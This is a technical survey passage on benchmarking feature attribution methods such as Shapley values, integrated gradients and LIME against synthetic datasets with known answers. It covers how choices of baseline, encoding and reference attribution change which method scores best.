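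*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a different, logical definition of what it means for a function to use a feature. Under this definition, a feature is relevant to an output only if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees that output. For AND at (0,1), the value $x_1 = 0$ guarantees an output of 0, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. Its Shapley value against the uniform background is nevertheless ⅛, because knowing only that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from ¼ to ½. The paper proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there are Boolean functions and inputs for which an irrelevant feature has the largest or joint-largest absolute Shapley value. This is a good reason not to read Shapley values as statements about guarantees, but it does not show an error in the averages themselves.

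### Interventional and observational Shapley values

A uniform background treats the features as independent. When they are correlated, there are two ways to fill in the unknown ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

$\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. The interventional version, also called marginal, draws them from the data regardless of the known values. The observational version, also called conditional, draws them from rows that agree with the known values.

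Let the model be $f = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, and let both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5. The row to explain is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The interventional and observational expectations of the output are both 0 when no feature is known and both 1 when $x_1$ is known. When only $x_2$ is known, the interventional expectation is still 0, but the observational one is 0.5, because rows with $x_2 = 1$ have an average $x_1$ of 0.5.

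| | $x_1$ arrives first, then $x_2$ | $x_2$ arrives first, then $x_1$ | Average credit ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 | (1, 0) |
| Observational | 1, then 0 | 0.5, then 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) |

At a correlation of $\rho$, the unused feature gets $\rho/2$. Its credit would change if the population changed, even if nobody touched the model.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a binary version of this example, with two features that are always equal, to argue that the observational version is a mistake. By an axiom of the Shapley value, a player who never contributes gets nothing, yet here an unused feature gets credit. They explain that the axiom applies to the game $v$, and conditioning creates a game in which $x_2$ does contribute. Their remedy is causal. A program's inputs cause its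 output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find an input's effect, one sets it by hand and lets the others vary as they normally would, which gives the interventional formula. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were right to fill in the unknown features independently of the known ones, although they meant this only as an approximation.

The interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that real rows never contain, such as a toddler with a mortgage. Wilming and colleagues raised the same objection in the suppressor example.

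In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a linear model on American health-survey data to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but observational Shapley values still gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use this to detect when a model relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute that the developers left out. They add that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

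Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loan data to show where the interventional version does better. They let each applicant reset up to ten features to their average values, starting with the ones that Shapley values ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen because, as they point out, a feature's interventional value in a linear model is exactly the change in log-odds from resetting it to its mean. The test illustrates what the interventional value means but is weak evidence that it is the better explanation.

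Their test of the opposite case is more informative. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. That credit can be correct here because the target is the ground truth of the data. Interventional values did about as well when an elastic net, which shares weight within correlated groups, replaced the lasso. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

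Practitioners have not settled on either version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used implementation for decision trees, default to the interventional version, and objects that this inflates the importance of correlated features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version standard and omits the interventional one. A benchmark that uses "the Shapley value" as its reference therefore has to specify the version, or it will mark a correct calculation of the other one as an error. In the example above, the interventional answer (1,0) is the natural reference for testing faithfulness to the model. The two versions agree when the features are independent, so a designer who controls the data can avoid the choice by making them independent.

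### Choices that change the score

Attributions for XOR depend on how true and false are coded. Lee and colleagues code true as +1 and false as −1, so zero lies halfway between them and acts as an average of the two on the multilinear extension. XOR becomes $(1 - x_1x_2)/2$, and with a zero baseline both the Shapley value and integrated gradients give (−¼,−¼) at (1,1). With 0/1 coding, they give (0,0). Two teams could therefore both report "XOR, zero baseline" but use different references.

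Lee and colleagues reject zero as a baseline for their Boolean models because it is not a valid input. When AND or OR outputs true, they compare the input with the all-false input and divide the change in output equally among the features that differ. At (true, true), each feature gets half the change, which matches the Shapley value. They offer no reference attribution for other Boolean formulas because they found a baseline too hard to define, so they score attributions for those formulas by infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict changes in the output when the input is perturbed.

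Software usually turns a categorical column into several 0/1 columns, one per category (one-hot encoding). Users then want one score for the original column, but adding up the scores of the 0/1 columns can give a different result from treating the original as one feature. Suppose that a model approves a loan only if income is high, "owner" is 1 and "renter" is 0, and compare a high-income owner with a low-income renter. All three columns differ and are needed for approval, so each gets ⅓ of the credit and housing gets ⅔ in total. If housing counts as one feature, it gets ½. The sum is larger partly because the calculation includes impossible applicants, such as one who is both owner and renter.

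*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the Shapley values a "common misconception" and recommends the Owen value, which divides credit first between groups and then within them. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) computed the sums for a model whose coefficients depend on a category. The sums changed with the encoding, even in sign, and their sign often differed from that of the value computed without any encoding.

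Words that span several tokens raise the same problem. Suppose a word is split into two pieces and the output requires both pieces plus one other word. Adding the pieces' Shapley values gives the split word ⅔, averaging them gives ⅓, and treating the word as a unit gives ½. Adding therefore ranks the split word above the other word, while averaging ties them, even though the model is the same. A benchmark that plants or marks whole words has to apply the same rule to every method.

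*AGOP-IxG* takes absolute values in its linear reference and rescales them to add up to 1. The lender's attributions of +0.20, −0.30 and −0.45 would become 21%, 32% and 47%, which no longer show that income helped the applicant. With signed scores, large positive and negative errors can cancel. In their text test, Lee and colleagues divide the summed attribution of the planted word by only the positive attributions of the other tokens, so that errors can't cancel in the denominator. A signed ranking would also put both XOR features, which have ablation scores of −1, below a column that the rule doesn't use.

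A reference that only lists the features in use makes the fewest assumptions. It can catch credit given to an unused feature, but it can't test how credit is divided among the used ones. Exact values can test this, but they depend on a convention for dividing credit when features interact. In one of the models by Lee and colleagues, a yes/no feature $c$ sets the weight of a number $x$. Say the weight is 2 when $c = 0$ and 5 when $c = 1$, and the row is $x = 1$, $c = 1$. Their reference removes $x$ first, which takes the output from 5 to 0, and then $c$, which changes nothing, so $x$ gets 5 and $c$ gets 0. The Shapley value averages both orders and gives 3.5 to $x$ and 1.5 to $c$. An exact Shapley calculation would therefore count as inaccurate on this test, although it describes the model correctly.

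Other benchmarks favor gradients. On its interaction dataset, *AGOP-IxG* uses the true function's gradient times the input as the reference. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a column by one small step and record the change in output, which is close to a gradient. This avoids a distant baseline and keeps every altered row within the range of the data, but it measures local sensitivity. A method that compares the row with an average customer will lose points because it measures something else.

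Scoring attributions by correlation can hide these differences. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses exact Shapley values as a reference and scores each method by its Pearson correlation with them. If AND has an unused third column, ablation gives (1,1,0) and the Shapley values are (½,½,0). These lists correlate perfectly even though the amounts differ. For XOR with the zero baseline, the Shapley values are (0,0,0), and the correlation is undefined because the reference list is constant.

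### Interaction indices

Much of the trouble comes from squeezing a joint effect into separate scores. An interaction index gives the joint effect a score of its own. For two features it is

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

the part of the output that the two separate effects cannot account for. With the zero baseline it is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. The effect of each feature on its own is 0 for AND and 1 for the other two. These are the coefficients of the multilinear forms above, and together they describe each rule completely. The Shapley value adds half the interaction to each feature's own effect: 0 + ½ for AND, 1 − ½ for OR and 1 − 1 for XOR. So the tie between AND and OR, and the puzzling zeros for XOR, arise only when the interaction is split.

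Interaction indices still depend on conventions. With three or more features, the interaction between two features can depend on which others are present, and indices such as Shapley–Taylor differ in how they average over those cases. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) instead applies integrated gradients to the output of integrated gradients. For AND, this gives ¼ to each feature alone and ½ to the pair, whereas the index above gives 0 to each feature and 1 to the pair. According to the paper, only linear models have a canonical attribution.

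An interaction value also doesn't show how the features interact. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares OR with both conditions met and AND with only the first met, using a uniform background. In the OR case, either feature could replace the other. In the AND case, the unmet second condition keeps the first feature from having any effect. The interaction is −¼ in both cases. The features' own effects distinguish them, since both are +¼ for OR but the second feature's is −¼ for AND.

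Few benchmarks score interactions. The suite by Liu and colleagues and *XAI-Units* compare only one number per feature. Oh's benchmark does score interactions, and it separates the data's ground truth from the model's. It has eight synthetic functions of eight features, including XOR, a three-way product and a function whose interaction switches on and off. Oh first applied the indices to the true functions, so that any error came from the index, and then to random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on noisy samples.

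On the true functions, a Shapley interaction index called k-SII always ranked the interacting pairs first. On the trained models, 94–95% of its top-ranked pairs were correct, compared with 86–91% for Oh's method. Some of the remaining errors may come from the models, which can learn interactions that the true functions lack. Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure that describes a whole model instead of single rows, fell to 54% on boosted trees and 15% on neural networks.

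Oh then tested whether the methods could identify the type of interaction. k-SII never identified a replaceable or switched-off feature from its values for the feature and the pair alone. It identified 98% of the replaceable features and 75% of the switched-off ones when Oh added the partner's identity and the sign of the partner's own effect. But users don't have to know the partner. When Oh instead used the summed attribution of all the other features, k-SII identified the right type in 88–91% of cases overall, compared with 91–94% when the partner was known.

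For text, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to tell well-formed strings of an artificial language from slightly corrupted ones. In one language the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so no single symbol shows whether a string is well-formed. They kept only networks with 100% accuracy, reasoning that such a network must have learned the grammar. They then measured how high each index ranked the symbol pairs that the grammar links, on a scale where a random ranking scores about 0.5.

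Perfect accuracy rules out most shortcuts, but computing the indices also involves running the network on strings with blanked or replaced symbols, where the grammar does not determine its behaviour. One of the measures Jumelet and Zuidema tested is not an interaction index in the sense above, because it records the total effect of removing two symbols together. For a plain sum $x_1 + x_2$, it would give a large value even though the interaction is zero. Some indices recovered the grammar, but only with particular baselines, and results varied widely. Jumelet and Zuidema also ran the indices on a language model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable, and they warn that success on the artificial languages may not predict success there.

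## Tabular datasets generated from known formulas

A researcher builds a tabular benchmark from a formula by drawing random values for the columns, computing each row's label with the formula and deriving a reference attribution. The researcher then trains a model on the rows, checks that it predicts well, runs an attribution method on it and compares the method's scores with the reference. The hard parts are deriving the reference and showing that the model learned the formula rather than something else that predicts the same labels. Generators, including those in the benchmark suites XAI-Bench and OpenXAI, differ mainly in how they handle these two problems.

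Cortez and Embrechts made five regression and five classification datasets, and fitted neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and decision trees to them. Most of the data come with rminer, Cortez's package for the R language. For one dataset, rminer's *Importance* help page gives the intended answer as an ordering: $x_1$ and $x_2$ together matter more than $x_3$, and $x_4$ has no effect. rminer's *sin1reg* help page has a simpler formula of the same kind:

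$$y = 0.7\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_1}{2000}\right) + 0.3\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_2}{2000}\right)$$

The weights, 0.7 and 0.3, describe the whole dataset, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that such answers cannot serve as references for single rows. For example, in a row with $x_1 = 900$ and $x_2 = 100$, $x_1$ contributes 0.69 to the output and $x_2$ only 0.05, compared with a baseline of zeros. Yet a small change in $x_2$ moves the output 2.7 times as much as the same change in $x_1$, because the first sine curve is almost flat at 900. Which feature ranks first therefore depends on whether we measure contribution or sensitivity, and the 0.7 to 0.3 split is wrong for both.

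If a formula is additive, $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, each feature has a single correct attribution once the baseline is fixed. Replacing feature $i$ with its baseline value $x'_i$ reduces the output by $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, whatever the other features are. Ablation, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give this difference as the attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark on such functions. It contains no interactions between features, so it doesn't test the cases where attribution methods disagree most.

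### Lists of relevant features

A dataset designer who wants features to interact can avoid dividing the credit among them by listing only which features matter. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) does this to test its method, L2X, which trains a network to pick the few features in each row that are most informative about another network's output. Each of the paper's four datasets has ten columns, all drawn from a standard normal distribution except the switch column described below. A row gets label 1 with probability $1/(1 + g(x))$, in the notation of *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022), which reuses the data.

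| Dataset | $g(x)$ | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | $\exp(x_1x_2)$ | $x_1, x_2$ |
| Orange skin | $\exp(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_4^2 - 4)$ | $x_1$ to $x_4$ |
| Nonlinear additive | $\exp(-100\sin(2x_1) + 2\lvert x_2\rvert + x_3 + e^{-x_4})$ | $x_1$ to $x_4$ |
| Switch | Orange skin on $x_2$ to $x_5$, or additive on $x_6$ to $x_9$ | $x_1$ and the four in use |

In the orange-skin data, one class lies mostly inside a four-dimensional sphere and the other outside it. In the switch data, $x_1$ comes from one of two normal distributions, centred on 3 and −3, and the formula for the label depends on which one.

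Chen, Song and colleagues trained a network on each dataset and recorded how highly each method ranked the true features in 10,000 rows. Every method was close to perfect on the orange-skin data. L2X, SHAP and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline back through the network) did best on XOR. L2X beat every other method on the additive and switch data.

The test is valid only if the networks used the listed features. Chen, Song and colleagues judged this a safe assumption based on the networks' error rates, but the formulas cast doubt on it. The XOR labels are so noisy that even an ideal classifier would be right on only about 63% of rows. In the additive formula, the sine term swings between −100 and 100, while the other three terms usually add up to a few units. A rule that uses only the sign of $\sin(2x_1)$ picks the more likely label in about 99% of rows, so a low error rate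 is almost no evidence that a network uses $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. L2X had its clearest wins on the additive dataset and on the switch data, half of which use the same formula.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) found that L2X often omits the switch feature, which determines the formula used to generate each row's label. On three datasets with a switch, L2X selected that feature in only 24%, 31% and 62% of rows. L2X trains its selector together with a predictor that receives only the selected features. If $x_1$ is the switch, and the selector picks $x_2$ to $x_5$ for rows that use one formula and $x_6$ to $x_9$ for rows that use the other, the predictor can infer the formula from the selection without receiving $x_1$. The label still depends on $x_1$, so an explanation that omits it leaves out an important feature.

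True/false data allow a much stricter check of the model. University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* have 12 Boolean columns and 4,096 rows, one for every possible combination of values. The label is computed from the first few columns, for instance as f1 XOR f2, and an extra column lists the relevant features for each row. A network that labels all 4,096 rows correctly therefore matches the formula on every valid input. The columns are also independent, because every combination is included, so the network cannot substitute one column for another. Only methods that evaluate the network between 0 and 1, as gradients do, can still be affected by behaviour that the formula does not determine.

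University of Würzburg's *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that many of the eight attribution methods tested failed on XOR, and that scores on the easier functions fell steadily as the functions grew more complex. Some of the XOR failures may be due to how the reference was defined, since exact Shapley values with a zero baseline are zero for both XOR features when both are true.

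*Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (Barr, Xu and colleagues, 2020) deliberately generates correlated columns in order to study them. Its generator uses a copula, a statistical tool for specifying how columns are correlated separately from how each column is distributed. It produces informative columns, which enter the formula; redundant columns, which are random weighted sums of the informative ones; and nuisance columns, which are pure noise. A sigmoid turns the formula's value into a probability, and a threshold turns the probability into a label.

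With the formula $y = x_1$, a logistic regression learned weights of 11.98 and 0.04, and the SHAP values for $x_1$ were about a hundred times those for $x_2$. Their harder formula, for two columns between −1 and 1, was

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi x_1^2}{180}\right) - \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_2}{180}\right) + x_1x_2.$$

Dividing by 180 makes the first two terms almost constant, and the whole expression stays within 0.02 of $1 + x_1x_2$, which is in effect a smooth XOR.

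When Barr and colleagues gave the two columns a correlation of 0.5 and trained a network on the new data, the SHAP values shrank. The values returned to roughly their old size when the researchers used the uncorrelated rows as SHAP's background. This happens because SHAP values add up to the output minus the average output. If the label follows the sign of $x_1x_2$, the correlation raises the share of positive rows from a half to about two thirds. The total credit for a positive row then falls from ½ to about ⅓, even if the network works as before.

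Adding two redundant and two nuisance columns had a larger effect. The redundant columns changed the SHAP values considerably, and summing the credit over all the columns did not recover the original values. The network may rely on redundant columns in place of the informative ones, as in the loan table with monthly and annual income. Barr and colleagues therefore provide single-row reference values only for some of the models trained without redundant or nuisance columns.

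### When the reference resembles a method

A reference that gives amounts needs a rule for computing them, and any attribution method that uses the same rule starts with an advantage. The plainest case is Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*. Their smallest dataset has 54 loan applicants with three coded features: length of employment ($x_1$), credit score ($x_2$) and debt relative to income ($x_3$). For applicants who have a job, the formula is

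$$8(x_1 - 2)^2 + 3x_2^3 - x_3^4 + 4,$$

and the lender accepts anyone who scores 32 or more. Two larger datasets use equations for the energy consumed by travel.

To get a reference for LIME, Amiri and colleagues ran LIME's last steps on real rows instead of artificial ones. They took the rows most similar to the applicant, fitted the same kind of linear regression that LIME fits, and used its coefficients as the reference. The comparison can reveal errors caused by the artificial rows, but if a linear model describes the formula poorly near an applicant, the reference contains the same error as LIME.

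LIME nevertheless did poorly. On the loan data it put the three features in the reference order 18% of the time, compared with 17% expected from a random order. Amiri and colleagues suggest that LIME would do better if it were given the values each feature can take. But the reference itself is sensitive to the number of neighbouring rows used. When they used 5 rows instead of 25, half of the reference coefficients for debt became zero, and LIME's score on a distance-based measure rose from 0.47 to 0.60, an improvement they recognised as artificial.

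Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) revised the Würzburg test in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*. The original test counts a feature as relevant if it is decisive for the operation it feeds into. In "true AND false", only the false input is decisive. In "true OR true", neither input is, because changing either one alone leaves the output the same, but Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both still matter. They replace the list of relevant features with each feature's degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other features that must be changed, without flipping the output, before changing this feature flips it. If no such set of features exists, the responsibility is zero. When both inputs are true, each has a responsibility of ½ under OR and 1 under AND or XOR.

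They generated ten random formulas for each length from 3 to 10 variables and trained a network to 100% accuracy on each. They then measured how far each method's scores were from the responsibilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On ten-variable formulas that could include XOR and NOT, their own method, B-ReX, had the lowest divergence at 0.072, compared with 0.105 for integrated gradients, 0.122 for the plain gradient, 0.303 for Kernel SHAP and 0.342 for gradient times input.

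B-ReX searches for approximate degrees of responsibility, the same quantity the reference contains. Its win shows that the search is accurate, but not that Shapley values describe these networks badly, because Shapley values don't estimate responsibility. Another result is harder to explain by the choice of reference. When Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated the original kind of test on AND, a sampling estimate of the Shapley values found exactly the relevant features in 88% of rows, while Kernel SHAP did so in 7%. Both procedures estimate the same values, so a gap this large suggests estimation error at the software's default settings.

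### One small step

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their reference from the trained network, which avoids the question of whether the network learned the formula. Their table has three features, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of one hundredth. The label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_1}{2}\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_2}{2}\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_3}{2}\right) > 0.6.$$

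They trained a network on about four million rows. That is several times the number of distinct rows on the grid, so the network probably saw almost every possible input, and it reached a precision and recall of 0.98. The reference for each feature comes from lowering it by one level:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ one level lower}).$$

The similarity score compares two attributions as shares of a total. It adds up the smaller of the two shares for each feature, so identical attributions score 1.

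| Method | Similarity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | None |
| LORE | 0.784 | None |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 | Zeros |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | Zeros |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 | Zeros |
| LIME | 0.560 | Zeros |

LORE explains a prediction with rules learned from artificial rows similar to the one being explained, and the team converted these rules into scores. The six methods rank in the same order under a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

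Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current methods have significant limitations. The design suggests another reading, though this is an inference they did not test. The reference is nearly a gradient, so the gradient's score of 0.980 mostly confirms that two ways of computing a slope agree. The four lowest-scoring methods lose points because they compare the row with zeros.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model outputs $1/(1 + e^{-100(s - 0.6)})$, a smooth copy of the threshold, where $s$ is the weighted sum. For the row (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), $s$ is 0.69, and exact calculations give the following shares.

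| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-level drop (reference) | 20% | 48% | 32% | 1 |
| Gradient | 21% | 47% | 33% | 0.99 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.56 |

The Shapley values split the credit between $x_1$ and $x_2$ because the sum passes 0.6 only when both are present. This answer is correct, but it loses a third of the marks. One row cannot explain an average over many rows, but the published scores for Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients are about what error-free versions of these methods would get here. The ranking is useful to someone who wants to know which feature to adjust slightly, but gives little guidance to someone who wants to know why an applicant's score differs from a typical one.

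### Input times gradient

*AGOP-IxG* introduces a method of the same name and tests it on three generators. Each produces 20 columns and three classes. The formula computes a score for each class from the first five or six columns, adds noise and assigns the class with the highest score. In the linear data, each score is a weighted sum of five columns. The other two generators use these scores:

| Data | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
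|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | $\sin x_0 + x_1^2$ | $x_2x_3 + x_4$ | $\cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3^2$ |
| Interaction | $x_0x_1 + x_2$ | $x_3x_4 + x_5$ | $x_0x_3 + x_1x_4$ |

The reference is input times gradient, computed on the true score of the row's class. The tested method is also a form of input times gradient, but it first filters the gradient using the gradients of all the training rows. The filter strengthens the directions in which the network's output usually varies and removes the weakest ones.

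The table gives averages over four random seeds, each with new data and a new network. Rank correlation compares the order of the columns with the reference order, and precision is the overlap between the two sets of top columns. The table's last column gives the share of credit assigned to columns of pure noise, so lower is better.

| Data | Method | Rank correlation | Precision | Credit to noise |
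|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| | LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| | SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| | Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 |
| Sparse | AGOP-IxG | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.244 |
| | SHAP | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.403 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| | Input times gradient | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.461 |
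| | LIME | 0.358 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| Interaction | AGOP-IxG | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| | SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| | Input times gradient | 0.431 | 0.467 | 0.536 |
| | LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |

The reference is hardly circular on the linear data, because it measures each column from its mean, and Shapley values and integrated gradients with that baseline have the same target. On the interaction data, it favours one family of methods. For a class 0 row with $x_0 = x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and column means of zero, input times gradient credits each of the three columns with 1. Shapley values and integrated gradients split the product, as they do for AND, and give ½, ½ and 1. An exact Shapley calculation would therefore rank $x_2$ first where the reference has a three-way tie. This is again an inference from the design.

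The bias cannot explain the whole ranking, however. Plain input times gradient is the method closest to the reference, yet it came last or second to last in rank correlation on every dataset, and below SHAP each time. AGOP-IxG differs from plain input times gradient mainly in its filter, which suits these data well because the same 14 or 15 columns are noise in every row. A table in which a column matters only for a few unusual rows would be a harder test.

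The low precision on the sparse data is also partly due to the reference. Each class score uses only two or three columns, but the measure compares the top five, so columns tied at zero fill the remaining places. Some of those zeros are questionable. For a class 0 row, the reference assigns zero to $x_4$, although raising $x_4$ far enough would move the row to class 1. A network can represent that dependence by raising its output for class 1 or by lowering its output for class 0, and only the second would appear in an attribution for class 0.

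Credit to noise columns, which looks like the safest of the three measures, assumes that the networks ignored those columns. *AGOP-IxG* reports 100% accuracy on the training rows and about 85% on the test rows of the sparse data, and attributes the gap to noise in the labels. A network that fits noisy labels perfectly has memorised some of them, and the 15 irrelevant columns would help it tell those rows apart. The benchmark leaves out misclassified rows because the network may have used other features there, but the network may also rely on noise columns in rows that it classifies correctly. If so, a method that removes this credit matches the formula better but describes the network less accurately. Shuffling the noise columns and measuring how much the networks' outputs change would show whether the networks rely on them.

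## XAI-Bench and OpenXAI, two benchmark suites for tabular data

A benchmark suite packages datasets, models, attribution methods and scores together so that anyone can compare a new method with established ones under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues released XAI-Bench in 2021. Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) presented a rival suite in *OpenXAI*, partly to correct what they saw as faults in XAI-Bench. XAI-Bench uses the trained model's Shapley values as its main reference attribution. OpenXAI generates data with a known list of relevant features, but its published results use the weights of a logistic regression as the reference instead.

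### Exact conditional distributions

An observational Shapley value requires the model's expected output given some of the row's values, for every subset of features. With 11 features there are 2,048 subsets, and few real tables have enough rows that agree with a given row on even four or five columns. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the features from a distribution that they choose themselves, usually a multivariate Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Call the unknown features group 1 and the known ones group 2. Given the known values $x_2$, the unknown features are again Gaussian, with mean and covariance

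$$\mu^* = \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(x_2 - \mu_2), \qquad \Sigma^* = \Sigma_{11} - \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}.$$

For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, learning that one of them equals 1 moves the expected value of the other from 0 to 0.5 and cuts its variance from 1 to 0.75. (The paper prints a plus sign in the covariance formula. This must be a misprint, because the variance would then rise to 1.25, and knowing one Gaussian feature cannot make another less certain.)

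The distribution is exact, but a neural network's average output over it usually has no formula. Averaging the network's outputs on samples from the distribution estimates it with only sampling error. The suite has similar formulas for mixtures of Gaussians and for multinomial counts.

The labels are mostly sums of one-feature functions. In the nonlinear additive data, for example, the label before rescaling is

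$$\sin x_1 + |x_2| + x_3^2 + e^{x_4},$$

and a fifth feature has no effect. The linear and piecewise constant labels are also sums. Only the piecewise linear data contain an interaction, because the weights reverse their order when the features add up to less than zero. XAI-Bench therefore seldom tests cases like AND and XOR, and its difficulty comes from correlation between the features.

Correlation between features also changes the reference values. For example, a linear model could have weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 on five features with pairwise correlation 0.5. For a row in which every feature equals 1, the interventional Shapley values equal the weights. The observational values, by direct calculation, are 2.64, 2.32, 2.00, 1.68 and 1.36, so the feature that the model ignores gets about half as much credit as the most important one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly treats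 Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each way of filling in absent features. XAI-Bench includes both versions, and Liu and colleagues recommend the interventional one for questions such as why a model denied a loan.

### Five scores

GT-Shapley, the Pearson correlation between a method's attributions and the true Shapley values, is the score closest to a known-answer test. Correlation ignores constant shifts and scale, so the weights 4 to 0 in the five-feature example correlate perfectly with the observational values. A method that returned those weights would get a perfect score on that row, even though the two sets of numbers differ on the unused feature. On rows whose feature values are unequal, the two versions no longer correlate perfectly.

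The other four scores need no reference attribution:

- For faithfulness, one replaces each feature in turn with values drawn from its distribution given all the others. The score is the correlation between the resulting changes in output and the attributions.
- For monotonicity, one starts with no features known and adds them in order of attribution. The score is the share of consecutive steps in which the first feature changes the expected output more than the second.
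- ROAR is a version of remove-and-retrain, condensed into one number.
- For infidelity, one replaces features with noisy versions of their expected values, predicts the change in output by multiplying each feature's change by its attribution, and measures the error. Lower is better.

Infidelity and GT-Shapley favor different attributions even for a linear model. Suppose the output is $2x_1$, the mean of $x_1$ is 0 and the row has $x_1 = 3$. Resetting $x_1$ to its mean lowers the output by 6, so its Shapley value is 6. Infidelity multiplies the change in $x_1$, which is 3, by the attribution to predict the fall in output. The prediction is correct if the attribution is the weight, 2, but it is 18 if the attribution is the Shapley value.

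The published formulas for faithfulness and monotonicity also need care. The faithfulness formula uses the size of each output change but keeps the sign of each attribution. Under it, SHAP would average about zero on the linear data with independent features, since reversing the sign of every value in a row reverses the attributions but doesn't alter the sizes of the output changes. Yet most methods scored above 0.9 there, so the software presumably keeps both signs or drops both. For monotonicity, the text describes counting steps where the earlier feature has the larger effect, but the formula counts steps where the later feature does.

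Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network on the nonlinear additive data with a correlation of 0.5, and averaged ten trials.

| Method | GT-Shapley | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | ROAR | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.465 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.432 | 0.053 |
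| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.432 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.365 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.329 | 0.126 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.380 | 0.114 |

SHAPR is a variant of SHAP that estimates how the features depend on one another. It estimates the same quantity as the reference, the observational Shapley value, whereas SHAP assumes the features are independent. Part of the gap between 0.930 and 0.810 therefore reflects a difference in definition, not error in SHAP. MAPLE, which fits a linear model to similar rows, does best on infidelity, as one might expect of a method that returns slopes. L2X had only 1,000 training rows here, compared with a million in its original tests, so its scores here are weak evidence of how well the method works.

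The strangest result is for breakDown, which picks features greedily by their effect on the output. It agrees with the true Shapley values less than random numbers do, yet it ranks first on monotonicity. Liu and colleagues explain that a greedy method suits a metric that adds features one by one. But breakDown's monotonicity score is only slightly above that of random scores, at 0.562 compared with 0.525, and the other five methods are within 0.04 of random.

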